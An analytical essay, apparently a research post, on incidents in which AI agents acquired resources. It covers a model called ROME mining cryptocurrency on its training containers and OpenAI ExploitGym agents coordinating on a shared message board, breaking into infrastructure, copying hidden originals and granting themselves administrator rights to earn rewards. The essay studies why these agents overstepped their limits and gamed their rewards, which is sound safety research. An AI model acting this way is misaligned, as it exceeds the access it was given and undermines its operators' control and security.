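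ROME could have learned this behavior from text. People write about mining cryptocurrency on servers and setting up remote connections to them. ROME's developers drew training material from more than 20,000 code repositories and from developer forums, and also trained it on attempts by other models. An agent with this background might occasionally run such commands even if no reward had favored them. This could be tested by giving the same tasks to the model as it was before reinforcement learning and counting how often it ran such commands.

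Impossible tasks clearly mattered at OpenAI. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Part of the gap arises because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the board. Some of the 198 may also be very hard rather than impossible.

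An agent that is certain to fail by ordinary means loses nothing by trying something else if the reward doesn't penalize it. The earlier cases in training followed the same pattern, since some documents wouldn't open and a file was missing. But an impossible task doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make an agent do this. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. If even 20,000 had been spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model had solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board.

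Faults in the environments let the agents acquire these resources. The message board was possible because the agents shared a login and a store that any of them could write to, and OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Similarly, ROME could mine only because its containers could reach the processors. These faults don't explain why the agents took advantage of them, especially in ROME's case, where mining didn't help with the task.

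The evidence that training rewarded acquiring resources is much stronger for OpenAI's agents than for ROME. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it, and earned a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time, but the website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and also earned a reward.

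Probing of this kind became more common during one of the research model's training runs. We would expect this if the reward encouraged probing, but there is no parallel run without those rewards to compare it with. The model was also becoming more capable, and its developers were training it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

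These explanations are compatible. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to look around, a faulty environment gives it something to find, and rewarding it for using what it finds makes later agents more likely to look. The agents may still have learned something narrower than a general wish for resources. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A habit that depends this much on instructions looks more like part of a task-conditioned policy than a fixed drive, although new instructions could also suppress a drive without removing it.

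Both companies found agents acquiring resources more than once, but only OpenAI's cases clearly span different tasks, from spreadsheets to software attacks. OpenAI also found that agents had used a few outside accounts in other evaluations. Cases from such varied tasks are better evidence of a general habit than any number of cases from ExploitGym would be. However, the investigators were searching for examples, and the habit, like cheating that spreads between graded tasks, may extend only to work that agents expect a program to score.

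### Why the reports can't give a rate

To know how often agents acquire resources, we need to count the runs in which they could have done so and didn't. ROME's developers don't say how many episodes were involved. If the agent had a million chances to mine, their account would fit both ten episodes of mining (a rate of one in 100,000) and 10,000 (one in 100). It also covers only what they detected, and a firewall can miss traffic that looks ordinary.

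The OpenAI case has better numbers, but OpenAI withheld the exact total of agents. The 1,200 agents on the board were 6% of the total if 20,000 ran, and 1.3% if 90,000 ran. Neither percentage would be a good estimate of how often a single agent acts this way, because the agents' decisions were not independent. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the intrusion, but they had read the same messages and sometimes followed one another's instructions. Likewise, the more than 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded all belong to one campaign.

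The number of times agents started a message board without copying an existing one would be more informative. This happened at least twice on July 8 alone, because the agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. If the agents ran the same model, these two events aren't fully independent, because the agents would have learned the same things in training.

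Any rate from this evaluation would also be a poor guide to how often agents seek extra access in ordinary work, such as fixing a bug. OpenAI ran the July agents with reduced safeguards, on tasks that called for attacking software, and let some of them work for days. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to use the board.

OpenAI's later review covered millions of attempts, including uneventful ones, so the company may be able to compare how often agents sought extra access on solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without shared storage, at each stage of training. The incidents alone don't allow these comparisons. The charts in OpenAI's technical report show that the rates rose over a single training run, but they can't separate the effects of solvability, shared storage and training stage.
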